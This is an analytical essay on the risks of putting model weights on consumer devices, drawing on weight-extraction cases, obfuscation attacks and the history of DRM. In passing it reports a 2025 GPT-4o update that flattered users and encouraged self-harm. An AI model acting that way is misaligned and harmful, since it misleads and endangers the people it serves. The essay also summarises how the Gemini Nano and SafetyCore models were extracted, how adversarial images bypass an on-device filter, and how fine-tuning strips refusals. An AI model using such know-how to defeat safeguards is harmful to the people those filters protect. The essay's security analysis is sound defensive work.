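# Shipping AI models to consumer devices: deciding what to release when the weights can be extracted

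## What changes when a model runs on the user's device

An on-device model is an AI model that is stored and runs on the user's own phone or computer, or in their browser. A hosted model runs on servers, and users send it requests over a network without receiving the model. At the end of 2026, the main on-device models are Apple's AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, built into its devices; Google's Gemini Nano, built into Android phones and the Chrome browser; and Microsoft's Phi Silica, built into some Windows laptops, and Phi-4-mini, built into its Edge browser. Microsoft is also previewing a newer model, Aion, in Edge (Microsoft, 2026).

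*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists faster responses and better privacy among the benefits of running a model locally, and tight limits on the model's size and more maintenance work among the drawbacks. The developer also loses some of the control that a server operator has, because the model has to be on the device to run, and the device's owner can try to copy it.

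### Weights, and how developers make them small

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the outputs. A model's parameters are its weights plus a few other learned numbers, so a "3-billion-parameter model" has about three billion of these numbers in total.

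Inference means running a trained model. The program combines an input with the weights to produce an output. If the output is text, the program produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to adapt a model to a task or change how it behaves. Because it starts from weights that already work, it takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training.

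Two other techniques help developers fit a useful model onto a phone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training a smaller or weaker "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Quantization keeps the same number of weights but stores each one in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, three billion weights fill about 6 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone to hold in memory alongside everything else. Apple (2025) described an on-device model of roughly that size with 2-bit quantization. At 2 bits per weight, three billion weights fill about 0.75 gigabytes, but each weight can take only four values, so the rounding is severe. To compensate, Apple used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work after they are rounded.

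A user might ask a phone to summarise a long email thread. If the model is local, the phone loads the weights from storage into memory, runs the thread through them and displays the summary. This works without a signal, and the developer has no record of the request unless the app reports back. If the model is hosted, the phone sends the thread to a data centre, where a machine that holds the weights does the same kind of computation. The machine's operator can check the request against a filter, log it, count it against a quota or refuse it, and can replace the model without the user noticing.

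### Four powers of a host

The server operator in that example can keep the weights secret, see how people use the model, correct it for everyone at once, and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same abilities as ones a developer loses after publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer that ships a model inside a product is between these two cases, and how much control it keeps differs for each ability.

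The most direct change is that the model's weights become harder to keep secret. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome was downloading a large AI file without asking users first. A reporter checking the story for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found a file of more than 4 gigabytes named "weights.bin" in a normally hidden folder on a Mac. Getting a model to work outside the product takes more than finding the file, and a developer can make it harder by encrypting the file or relying on special hardware. But an attacker can buy the device in a shop, whereas stealing a hosted model first requires breaking into a data centre. Hosting doesn't guarantee secrecy either, as Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced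 attackers.

A host can also ask customers who they are, look for patterns of misuse in their requests and close the accounts of people who break the rules. With a local model, the requests stay on the device. A shipper could have the product send reports home, but that would reduce the privacy that made running the model locally attractive, and a copy running outside the product would send nothing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who lacks this information also cannot trace an incident to its source. They add that a host also has a limited view, because it sees the requests that pass through its service but much less of what customers do with the answers.

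A company that ships a model to users' devices keeps more of its power to correct the model than of the other powers it would have as a host. The standard example of a host correcting a model dates from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. As Casper and colleagues recount, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. A shipper with a working update channel can do something similar, but more slowly. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when it starts up, downloads the whole model in the background and then switches to it without downtime. It checks daily for new versions of the small add-on weights that specialise the model for tasks such as proofreading. Microsoft replaces Phi Silica through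 Windows Update.

An update channel cannot reach every device at once. A laptop keeps the old model if it stays offline or its owner blocks updates, and older hardware may never run the new one. Google (2026) said in April that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices. Four months later, Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported that Google's official list for the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, had seven phones on it. Google can still patch the older versions, but a fix that ships only with the new generation won't reach most existing users.

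The fourth power is withdrawal, which a host can do without its users' consent by ceasing to serve the model. Chrome can do a limited version of this on the user's device. It deletes Gemini Nano, even in the middle of a session, when free disk space runs low, when a company's administrators disable the feature, or when a user has failed to meet other eligibility criteria for 30 days. Google does not list safety recalls among the reasons for deletion, although the same mechanism could presumably carry one out. It would delete only the copy that Chrome manages, and not one that somebody had saved to an external drive.

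Developers can keep some of these powers while giving up others. Apple runs its larger models on Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests, so it keeps the weights and can replace or retire the models as any host can. But it designed the system so that user data is "never stored or shared with anyone, including Apple", which means it gives up most of its ability to see how the models are used. Chrome runs Gemini Nano on the user's device, so the user has the model file and requests stay local, but Google can still update and delete the model on most machines.

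The developer's powers to update a model, delete it and monitor its use depend partly on keeping the weights secret. Once somebody extracts a usable copy from the product, updates and deletion commands no longer reach that copy, and the developer gets no reports on its use. How much this matters depends on whom the developer is worried about. The great majority of users will never open the folder containing the weights, and a correction sent through the update channel works well for them. It won't change the copies taken by the few people who wanted a model the developer couldn't reach.

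### What a copied weights file allows

Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere at their own expense, and the developer has no account to close. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview about the theft of much larger models with the head of a research centre at RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train, and said that anyone who already has a large language model's weights can usually run it for less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The thief still needs some understanding of machine learning and perhaps the model's exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. Training and running costs are both far lower for a model that fits on a phone, and the architecture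 should be less of an obstacle because the product has to contain a program that runs the model.

The second use is retraining, which takes few resources because it can be done by training a small number of added weights. Chrome's add-on weights use this method, called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model runs with W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, they hold 128,000 in total, or 0.8 percent as many numbers to train. Google uses LoRA to adapt a base model for proofreading, and someone with a copy of that model can use the same method to adapt it for other purposes.

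Someone who copies a model can run it without its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a copier can leave them behind. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo them. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of downloadable text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

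A copy also lets people study the model closely. They can trace its internal calculations, or try millions of inputs in search of one that defeats it, without anyone tracking their attempts. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where a host's monitoring would make those weaknesses harder to find directly. A developer whose small and large models are closely related has some reason to take this seriously. Apple, for example, says that all its current models started from a common foundation before being specialised.

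The file does not contain the training code or the training data, apart from any fragments the model has memorised, so someone who copies it can modify the model but cannot repeat the process that produced it. It also lacks the original full-precision weights, which cannot be recovered from the quantized ones because many different original values round to the same stored value. This loss of precision offers little protection, because the copier still gets the version the developer tuned to work well in the product. It probably hinders someone planning heavy retraining more than someone who only wants to run the model.

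The device also lacks the larger models in the same family, which may be the most important omission for the developer. Someone who extracts a 3-billion-parameter model from a phone gets only that model, and the larger ones remain on the developer's servers. Even the local file can vary with the hardware. Chrome measures the speed of the computer's graphics chip and then downloads a variant with either about 4 billion or about 2 billion parameters, so a determined copier will use a fast computer to get the larger one.

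### Shipped, extracted and published

A weights file that has left the developer's servers can be in one of three states, even if its contents are identical in all three.

A model is shipped when it sits inside a product and users have permission to use it only through that product. That permission can still allow a lot of use. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) notes that any script on a current Mac can send a prompt to Apple's larger on-device model, although Apple's licence bars decompiling and reverse engineering. Simon kept to those terms and, although the model was on the machine, opened no model file and studied it from outside by measuring memory, power and disk reads.

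A file is extracted when someone has a usable copy that the developer did not mean to hand over. The copy may stay with one person or end up on a public download site, and the developer may not find out which. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This should give little reassurance to a developer shipping weights on devices, because they were concerned with expensive closed models that a thief would first have to gain access to. They also expect stolen weights to carry risks similar to those of published ones, potentially without the mitigations that a deliberate release can include.

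A developer publishes a model by letting anyone download its weights, usually under a licence and often with documentation. The result is called an open-weight model. A developer can release closely related models in different ways. Google publishes Gemma 4 and uses it as the base for Gemini Nano 4, which it ships inside phones. Publication spreads copies much faster than a leak from a single device is likely to. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Download sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

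A developer can publish a model it has so far only shipped or hosted, but it cannot make a published model secret again. Extraction is just as hard to reverse, and someone other than the developer decides when it happens.

### The order of the decisions

A developer about to ship a model first decides whether to treat it as public from that day, and then how much to spend on protecting the file anyway. The next decisions are which tasks need a local model, which models should stay on servers, and how much monitoring of use to give up to protect users' privacy. If the small model was trained from a larger one, the developer also has to check what a copy would reveal about the larger model. The developer then tests the model on the assumption that an attacker has the weights, and reviews the safety frameworks and regulations that apply to the release and the legal remedies that would remain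 after an extraction. With those answers, the developer can decide whether to publish the weights, ship them closed or keep the model hosted.

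## Deciding whether to treat a shipped model as public

In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained why Google had decided to make its small models for phones, glasses and robots open. He was speaking on *How to Build the Future*, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to the automatic transcript, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he said that such models are "vulnerable anyway" once they are on devices, and "might as well be actually fully open". He gave other reasons too, including a wish for Western open models to compete with Chinese ones, so it is hard to know how much the risk of extraction influenced the decision.

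Other organisations share this concern but reach different conclusions. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, recommends that developers "store weights on secure servers, not local devices". The reason it gives is that servers reduce exposure to extraction; it does not predict that local weights will leak. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) describes customers' hardware as potentially hostile but does not conclude that a model sent there is lost. It advises releasing weights only to machines that can prove which software they are running.

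Google releases the weights of its small models, RAND would keep weights off devices, and Microsoft would ship them with protection against extraction. Which approach makes sense depends on how strong the argument is that shipped weights will inevitably leak.

### The argument and the defences against it

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The device has to hold usable weights while the model runs.
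2. The device's owner controls it, with no time limit.
3. One successful copy is enough for everyone.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.

If all four premises hold, the weights stay secret only until one capable device owner extracts and shares them. Developers have tried to make each premise false, with mixed results.

Even if the stored file is encrypted, the program has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), an analysis of 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app markets, found that 41 percent of the apps with local models did not protect them. It also reports recovering encrypted models from other apps using what it calls unsophisticated analysis. A developer can try to keep the decrypted weights hidden by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip meant to hide code and data even from the device's owner,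 as *TZ-LLM* (2025) does with a whole language model.

Obfuscation needs less from the hardware. The developer disguises the weights so that an attacker cannot directly use what they find on the device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI models on phones, describes a scheme called DynaMO that cut weight extraction from about 99 percent to 53 percent but used 28 percent more memory. The survey also finds that obfuscation in general is limited because the disguised model still has to produce the original's outputs for a legitimate user. The hidden pieces therefore have to be combined somewhere while the model runs, and an attacker can look there.

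Developers cannot easily take away the owner's control of the device. Some schemes make a model work properly only inside the app it shipped with. One of them, MMGuard, protected 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to their start-up time. But Huang and colleagues point out that the code performing the check is also on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study and change it. Microsoft proposes leasing access to the weights for a limited time, with the device renewing the lease by proving again that it is in an approved state. This suits connected devices better, since a disconnected device cannot receive a live revocation. Anyone who extracts the weights during a lease can also keep using them after it expires.

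Developers usually send the same weights to everyone, which makes an attacker's work reusable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 model files from the iPad's system software with the iPhone's versions and found them all identical. A developer could in principle give each device slightly different weights. This might reveal whose copy had leaked, but other people could still run the leaked copy.

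Watermarking is the nearest technical substitute for recalling copies. It adjusts the weights so that the developer can later recognise its own model by its outputs. Huang and colleagues describe a tool that did this successfully for 327 of the 403 Android apps its developers tried. A thief may weaken the watermark by converting the model to another format. Even an intact watermark can't delete copies, but it gives the developer evidence to show to a court or a download site.

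### How likely a leak is

A simple probability model makes the argument look close to conclusive. Suppose that n capable people try to extract the weights, and that each has a probability p of getting a usable copy and sharing it. If their results are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person has only a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent with 100 people and about 99 percent with 1,000. It passes 50 percent at 139 people. A thousand capable and curious owners doesn't seem like many for a model as widely installed as Gemini Nano.

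The attempts are not independent, because all of these people face the same lock. If it has no flaw within their reach, the thousandth person will fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the lock is sound and stops everybody, and a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw which each person has a 5 percent chance of finding. Each person's overall chance of success is still 0.5 percent. But if n people try, the chance of a leak is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.95^n), which is about 10 percent for either 100 or 1,000 people.

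In this second version, the number of people trying to extract the weights hardly matters. The risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the protection is sound, which a developer can't easily measure. That chance may also fall as attackers learn new techniques, so a developer shouldn't treat it as fixed at launch.

Different protection schemes can also share flaws. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of schemes that split the work between a small trusted part of the chip and an ordinary graphics processor. The trusted part disguises a weight matrix W, the graphics processor multiplies the input X by the disguised matrix, and the trusted part undoes the disguise to get XW. Adding a random matrix R to W would hide it well, but the trusted part would then have to compute XR to subtract it,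 which is as much work as computing XW directly. The schemes therefore use disguises that take less computation, such as shuffling or rescaling the matrix's columns.

Zhou and colleagues found that these lightweight disguises, even in combination, leave the directions of the columns largely recognisable to someone who has the public model the developer started from. One attack produced close substitutes for models protected by several schemes published at leading conferences. The attack would be harder if the starting model had never been public, because it relies on comparing the disguised model with the public one. The researchers' stronger scheme resisted the attack, but they tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it is universally secure.

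Many models now on people's devices have no protection against extraction. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple's system software and devices and found readable weights in 368 of them. These were small models for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery charging. The study did not test Apple's main language model. For a file with readable weights, p is probably close to 1 for anyone with the right skills, though it is uncertain whether anyone will try.

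### Two models that people copied

People have tried to extract Gemini Nano's weights. In June 2024 Google was testing the model in Chrome Canary, the browser's experimental edition. Users had to change two settings and download the model manually, according to Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024). *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, a page for a converted copy, gives a version label dated 5 June. On 25 June, Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) mentioned an unofficial dump of the weights. If that dump was the same version, someone had copied and posted it within three weeks, while the feature was still experimental.

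The whole of Gemini Nano was extracted from Chrome as a 1.78-gigabyte file holding 3.24 billion parameters. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* included a small web page for running the file outside Chrome's own feature, using free software from Google. At least two accounts put files of this size on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano* was still there five months after the upload, and oongaboongahacker's *Gemini-Nano* after nine, so by then Google had either not asked for their removal or not obtained it. More recently, SanFengLee's *Upload 6 files* added to another collection of Gemini Nano files from Chrome.

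Chrome kept the weights in an ordinary file, so the episode doesn't show how long good protection would last. It is fairly strong evidence on the other points, because volunteers with no obvious financial motive copied a well-known company's model within weeks, and their copies stayed available.

The other case is the model in SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024 that checks images for nudity so that Google Messages can blur them. The check runs on the phone to keep people's pictures off Google's servers. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) obtained the complete model, unencrypted, from a Pixel 6. They don't report how long this took, but they published less than a year after the service launched.

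Researchers who had the weights of the model Google Messages uses to blur explicit images could calculate small changes to an image that would reverse the model's classification. They altered harmless pictures this way and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred them all. They write that the same procedure gets explicit images past the filter, though for ethical reasons they did not illustrate this. Because all Android devices share the model, someone who has the weights can prepare images that work on other people's phones without passing the weights to anyone. When a model is meant to stop an adversary, one person with a private copy can therefore do much of the damage of a public leak.

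Guyomard and colleagues work for Skyld AI, which sells protection for models, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. They describe the extraction in enough detail for others to check it, including the software version numbers. Their broader claim that encryption would not have been enough is plausible, given what the 2020 study of Android apps found, but the SafetyCore case doesn't test it because the file was not encrypted.

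### What the objections change

It is quite possible that nobody will try to extract a shipped model. Agyemang and colleagues believe that theirs is the first systematic security analysis of the models inside Apple's system software, although they found readable weights in a version as old as iOS 12. Others may have copied these files privately, but probably few people want a model that predicts when a phone will finish charging, while many want a general-purpose language model from a famous laboratory. Developers can estimate how many people will try by asking what an extracted copy would offer that people cannot already download for free. If it would offer very little, few people should try, and a successful extraction should do little harm.

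A leak may also come too late to matter much commercially. Under the independent version of the probability model, if ten capable people try each month and each has a 0.5 percent chance, it takes about 14 months for a leak to become more likely than not. Hassabis told Y Combinator that Google assumes a leading model's abilities will reach very small models six months to a year later. If he is right about the pace, a small model that stays secret for 14 months will have lost most of its advantage by then. This is a reason to spend money on delaying a leak, though the Chrome file shows how short the delay can be without serious protection.

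The best-supported objection is that an extracted file is harder to use than a published one. Huang and colleagues list this among their open problems, noting that an attacker who can reach a model may still fail to recover it because of custom encryption or unusual software. An earlier survey with the same short title, *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), tried well-known research projects on real models and found obstacles to using the projects widely in practice. For example, Agyemang and colleagues recovered the network from Apple's text-message filter for American English, but not the component that turns a message into the network's numerical input. They had to invent a stand-in, so they could not say how the real filter would behave.

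The people who copied Gemini Nano had similar trouble when they tried to convert it from Google's format. The first conversion took more than seven hours on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, and according to its page, the code needed to run the model was missing. The person who made it later reported in BoscoTheDog's *Oh man*, a discussion thread about the model, that the conversion had been faulty. Another volunteer, who posted *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, did not know what licence applied, and that uncertainty would put off most businesses.

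Few people seem to have used the result. A saved copy of the first conversion's page shows 15 downloads in the previous month. Hassabis said that Google's open-weight Gemma models had about 40 million in two and a half weeks. The comparison is unfair because Gemma 4 is newer and better, and because a corrected conversion had replaced the one with 15 downloads. Still, such a large gap suggests that documentation, a licence and working software greatly affect how far a model spreads.

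I would not expect a developer to be able to rely on this difficulty for long, though, and the same thread shows why.

The repaired conversion took at most a minute, and its maker credited o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, with finding the improvements. Coding models have become far more capable since. No one else had to repeat the repair, because its maker posted the corrected weights for anyone to download.

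### What the planning rule should mean

Treating a shipped model as public is more useful as a planning rule than as a forecast. The developer assumes the exact file it is about to ship will be on a download site the next morning, and ships it only if it could accept the result. If a leak would cause serious and lasting harm, even a 10 percent chance may be too high, so it makes little difference to the decision whether the chance is 10 or 99 percent.

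The developer should leave anything that has to stay secret out of the product. Internal details are easy to leave in. Agyemang and colleagues examined 166 Apple models in one newer format, and all of them contained internal build identifiers. One description also included the address of an internal storage location. The identifiers gave the researchers no access, but a password in the same place might have. The developer should also assume that a determined person can remove the model's trained refusals, and can practice getting past any filter that runs on the device, as the SafetyCore researchers did. Before launch, it should decide what it would do about a leak that no update can undo.

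Even under this rule, protection can be worth paying for if it delays a leak by a year or keeps the model awkward to use. The rule also doesn't imply that the developer should publish the weights. Hassabis's "might as well" suits a company that wants as many people as possible to build on its small models and keeps its largest ones on servers. A company whose main product is a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop could lose much more by publishing than by risking a leak that may come late or never.

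Treating a shipped model as public is also too strong an assumption for some equipment that consumers don't control. A hospital might run a model on a locked-down machine that stays connected, renews its lease by proving what software it is running, and is covered by a contract with the developer. The premise that the owner has unlimited control is much weaker there than for a phone that anybody can buy and take apart at home. The developer could reasonably plan on the weights staying secret for some time if it has some evidence that the lock is sound and that a failure would be tolerable.

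## Judging how much protection to buy from the record of copy protection

Film studios and game publishers have spent about thirty years selling locked files to people who own the machines that open them. These locks are called digital rights management, or DRM. A studio encrypts a film, scrambling it so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can restore it. Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders, but DRM has to let customers watch a film while stopping those same customers from copying it. The studio therefore hides the key somewhere in the customer's player. A developer that ships encrypted weights is in much the same position, and the experience of these older industries gives some idea of how long such locks last and what they are worth.

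### How long the locks on films and games lasted

The lock on DVDs, the Content Scramble System, came into use around 1996. In October 1999 three programmers, two of them anonymous, released DeCSS, a program that removed it. The system had no way to cancel a leaked key, so the break worked on both existing and later discs. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, describes the code spreading through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law in principle made such tools a crime. The paper suggests that the lock lasted three years because, for most of that time, few people could have stored or shared a whole film. The break came very soon after compression, disk space and bandwidth made this practical.

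The studios designed the next system, AACS, to recover from leaks. It protected Blu-ray and its rival HD-DVD, and if a player's key leaked, producers could make new discs that the key would not open. The first discs went on sale in April 2006. By December people were unlocking individual titles. In February 2007 a hacker published a key that, according to *More AACS Cracking* (Schneier on Security, 2007), opened every disc in either format. The first discs to block the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, but on 17 May SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its product to open them.

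CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from a Princeton University research centre, explains why the studios kept falling behind the attackers. Their contracts gave player manufacturers ninety days' notice before a key stopped working, and even without that notice, pressing and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a second player and kept it secret until the studios had blocked all the public ones. Attackers also got faster with practice, because someone who has found the keys to a few discs knows where to look for the next. A later post on Freedom to Tinker counted four generations of keys, all broken.

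A simple model shows how much money such a race leaves for the studio. In CITP Blog's *AACS* (2007), the revenue that protection adds is highest on a disc's release and then decays exponentially, with a time constant L. Attackers crack a new player at random intervals that average C. If both sides play well, the studio keeps roughly this fraction of the revenue that perfect protection would have added:

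C / (C + L)

If attackers need three weeks on average and L is thirteen weeks, the studio keeps 3/16, or about 19 percent. The post's guess was that C would be weeks and L months, which was bad news for AACS. The formula also shows that a lock broken every time can still earn the studio something if it lasts a reasonable share of the product's commercial life.

Denuvo, which publishers build into PC games to stop people removing the licence checks, probably paid for itself for many of them. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls a long period when it was the only way to keep a big new release off pirate sites for more than a few minutes. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games that used Denuvo between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's summary, *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that a crack in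 the first week cost a publisher 20 percent of revenue, while one after six weeks cost 5 percent. For a game that would otherwise earn $20 million, protection that lasted six weeks and then failed completely would have saved about $3 million compared with a crack in the first week.

Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player counts, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. According to him, a game earns so little after twelve weeks that a crack makes practically no difference, and heise online's *Games* quotes his conclusion that publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses". InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that large publishers such as Square Enix often drop Denuvo about half a year after launch to avoid paying more for the licence. They presumably paid for the first six months because they thought the protection earned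 them something.

Denuvo's record has since got much worse. InternetUA reports that six well-known games were cracked in the space of about a day in September 2026. Most of these were old, but the same cracker, known as voices38, had needed only a month to crack the new game *Pragmata*, and another new release was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale. A second method leaves the protection in place and feeds it false information from a layer of software beneath the operating system, which requires switching off some of Windows' security features. Denuvo has sued voices38, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands* (2026) reports that a group using the second method has broken up and that a member cited legal action as a concern. A publisher that used the results from 2014 to 2022 to decide what a licence was worth would now be paying for weeks of protection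 that it might not get.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues wrote before AACS and Denuvo existed, and they expected such systems to fail. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copied files, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. Some users will be able to copy any widely distributed item.
2. People will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
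3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

It follows that popular material will leak, and that people who could never break the protection themselves will get copies from those who can. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a comment on the paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere". Biddle and colleagues used a similar phrase, "break once, break everywhere", for a different weakness, in which the method that breaks one player also breaks all the others. A model developer has to worry about both, because a single copied file is enough to spread the current model, and a reusable method will probably extract the next one as well.

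The argument depends on how easily copies travel, so locks can still be useful. Biddle and colleagues thought even a weak lock would be highly effective if people could share files only within small groups of friends. They had watched courts close Napster, a music-sharing service whose central index of files gave lawyers an obvious target. For AI models, the closest equivalent to that index is a public download site. The copies of Gemini Nano stayed on one for months, so a developer might slow the spread of a leaked model more cheaply by looking for copies and asking for their removal than by buying a stronger lock.

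They also thought that goods sold to companies were at less risk, since companies mostly try to stay within the law. A developer whose customers are businesses may therefore keep most of them after a leak. They also warned that copy protection can drive away paying customers, because a restricted song is worth less to its buyer than a free, unrestricted copy. They advised sellers to compete with the darknet on low cost and convenience, which for an on-device model includes speed.

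Biddle and colleagues were right about DVDs and Blu-ray, and eventually about most Denuvo games. They paid less attention to how long a leak takes, which turned out to matter a lot to companies that earn most of their money in a few weeks. They also excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument because the owners of such secrets don't distribute them widely. A model installed on a few hundred machines in a hospital is more like those secrets than like a film.

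### Hiding keys inside software

White-box cryptography tries to hide a key inside the program that uses it, because an ordinary computer often has no protected hardware to keep the key in. The developer builds the key into a large set of lookup tables, so the program can decrypt a file without the key itself ever appearing in memory. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first such design for AES, the standard cipher, in 2002. Two years later Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed how to recover the key in about a billion steps, which is little work for a computer. In a public contest in 2017, entrants submitted 94 designs and attackers broke them all, the last after 28 days.

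Commercial versions may last longer, since their makers keep the designs secret and can change them often. But even a version that works gives a model developer little protection, because it hides only the key to the weights file, and an attacker can copy the decrypted weights from memory without the key.

### How far the comparison carries over to models

Models share the features that made films and games easy to copy: the attacker owns the machine, and once one person breaks the protection, everyone can use the result. Biddle and colleagues observe that a pay-television company's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key, which is an argument against the usual practice of sending every customer the same weights. Someone who can reliably extract a model also has a reason to use SlySoft's tactic and keep quiet until the next model ships, so a few months without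 a public leak are weak evidence that the protection works.

Model weights are in one way easier to protect than films. A film has to reach the screen, so no lock can stop viewers from recording it. In 2006, for example, people found that the Print Screen key could take perfect copies of individual frames from some licensed Blu-ray players. A model's user needs only its answers, so the weights never have to leave the chip, and a lock that keeps them secret indefinitely is at least conceivable. An attacker can still train an imitation on the answers, but this takes more work than copying a file and gives only an approximation.

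A model is harder to protect than a copy-protection key because it is much larger. A player has to protect an AACS key of only 16 bytes. A language model has gigabytes of weights, and a conventional one uses nearly all of them for every token. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trusted execution environment on Arm chips, which most phones use, provides only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory. A model with three billion 8-bit weights takes up about a hundred times the upper figure.

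Small models also lose their value quickly. If Hassabis is right that very small models catch up with a leading model's abilities within six months to a year, a small model's commercial life is longer than a PC game's but much shorter than that of a film that sells for decades. In this respect small models are closer to games, for which copy protection seems to have worked best.

The comparison with copy protection fails for safety. A pirated film costs the studio a sale, and the studio can weigh that loss against the price of protection. A copied model without its safeguards can harm people who have never dealt with the developer, and those losses do not appear in the developer's accounts. They also may not shrink as the model loses commercial value. The model that Google Messages uses to blur explicit images earns nothing directly, but an attacker can benefit from a copy for as long as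 phones rely on that model.

### What protection for language models costs and achieves

*TZ-LLM*, a prototype from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs a whole model inside Arm's trusted execution environment. Since the phone cannot spare gigabytes of memory permanently, the system takes memory when a request arrives and returns it afterwards. The weights stay encrypted in storage. The model always uses its weights in the same order, so the system can fetch and decrypt the next weights while the chip calculates with the previous ones. The system also lets the protected model share the phone's AI accelerator with ordinary apps, through a trusted driver of about 1,000 lines that checks each protected job before starting it.

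*TZ-LLM* tested its prototype on a hobbyist circuit board with four models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of realistic tasks, users would have waited on average 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer for the first token than with unprotected models that also had to load from storage at each request, and text then appeared 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. Compared with a model already in memory, the delay before the first token was far worse for short chat prompts, with an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times. Keeping some weights in protected memory between requests reduces this delay. A simple version without the prototype's optimisations would have added 11.6 seconds to the start of each answer from the largest model.

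These drawbacks are small if the protection does keep the whole model hidden from the phone's operating system. The system's designers explain how it blocks several kinds of software attack, but their experiments measured speed, not how long it would withstand skilled attackers. They trust the chip and the software their system relies on inside the protected area, but not other programs there. They do not address attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing, attacks on the encryption itself, physical attacks on the memory, or attempts to stop the model from running, which would not reveal the weights. Leaving out physical attacks matters for consumer devices, because this type of protected area does not encrypt its memory and the owner can open the phone. Few owners have the skill or equipment to read the memory chips, but the weights would become public if even one of them succeeded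 and shared the result.

A developer may also be unable to get this protection. The prototype required changes to the trusted operating system, which the device's maker controls. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of supporting other companies' models and limited adoption on phones among the practical obstacles to hardware protection. Apple or Google can plan for hardware protection in their own phones, but the maker of an app that runs on many kinds of Android phone mostly can't.

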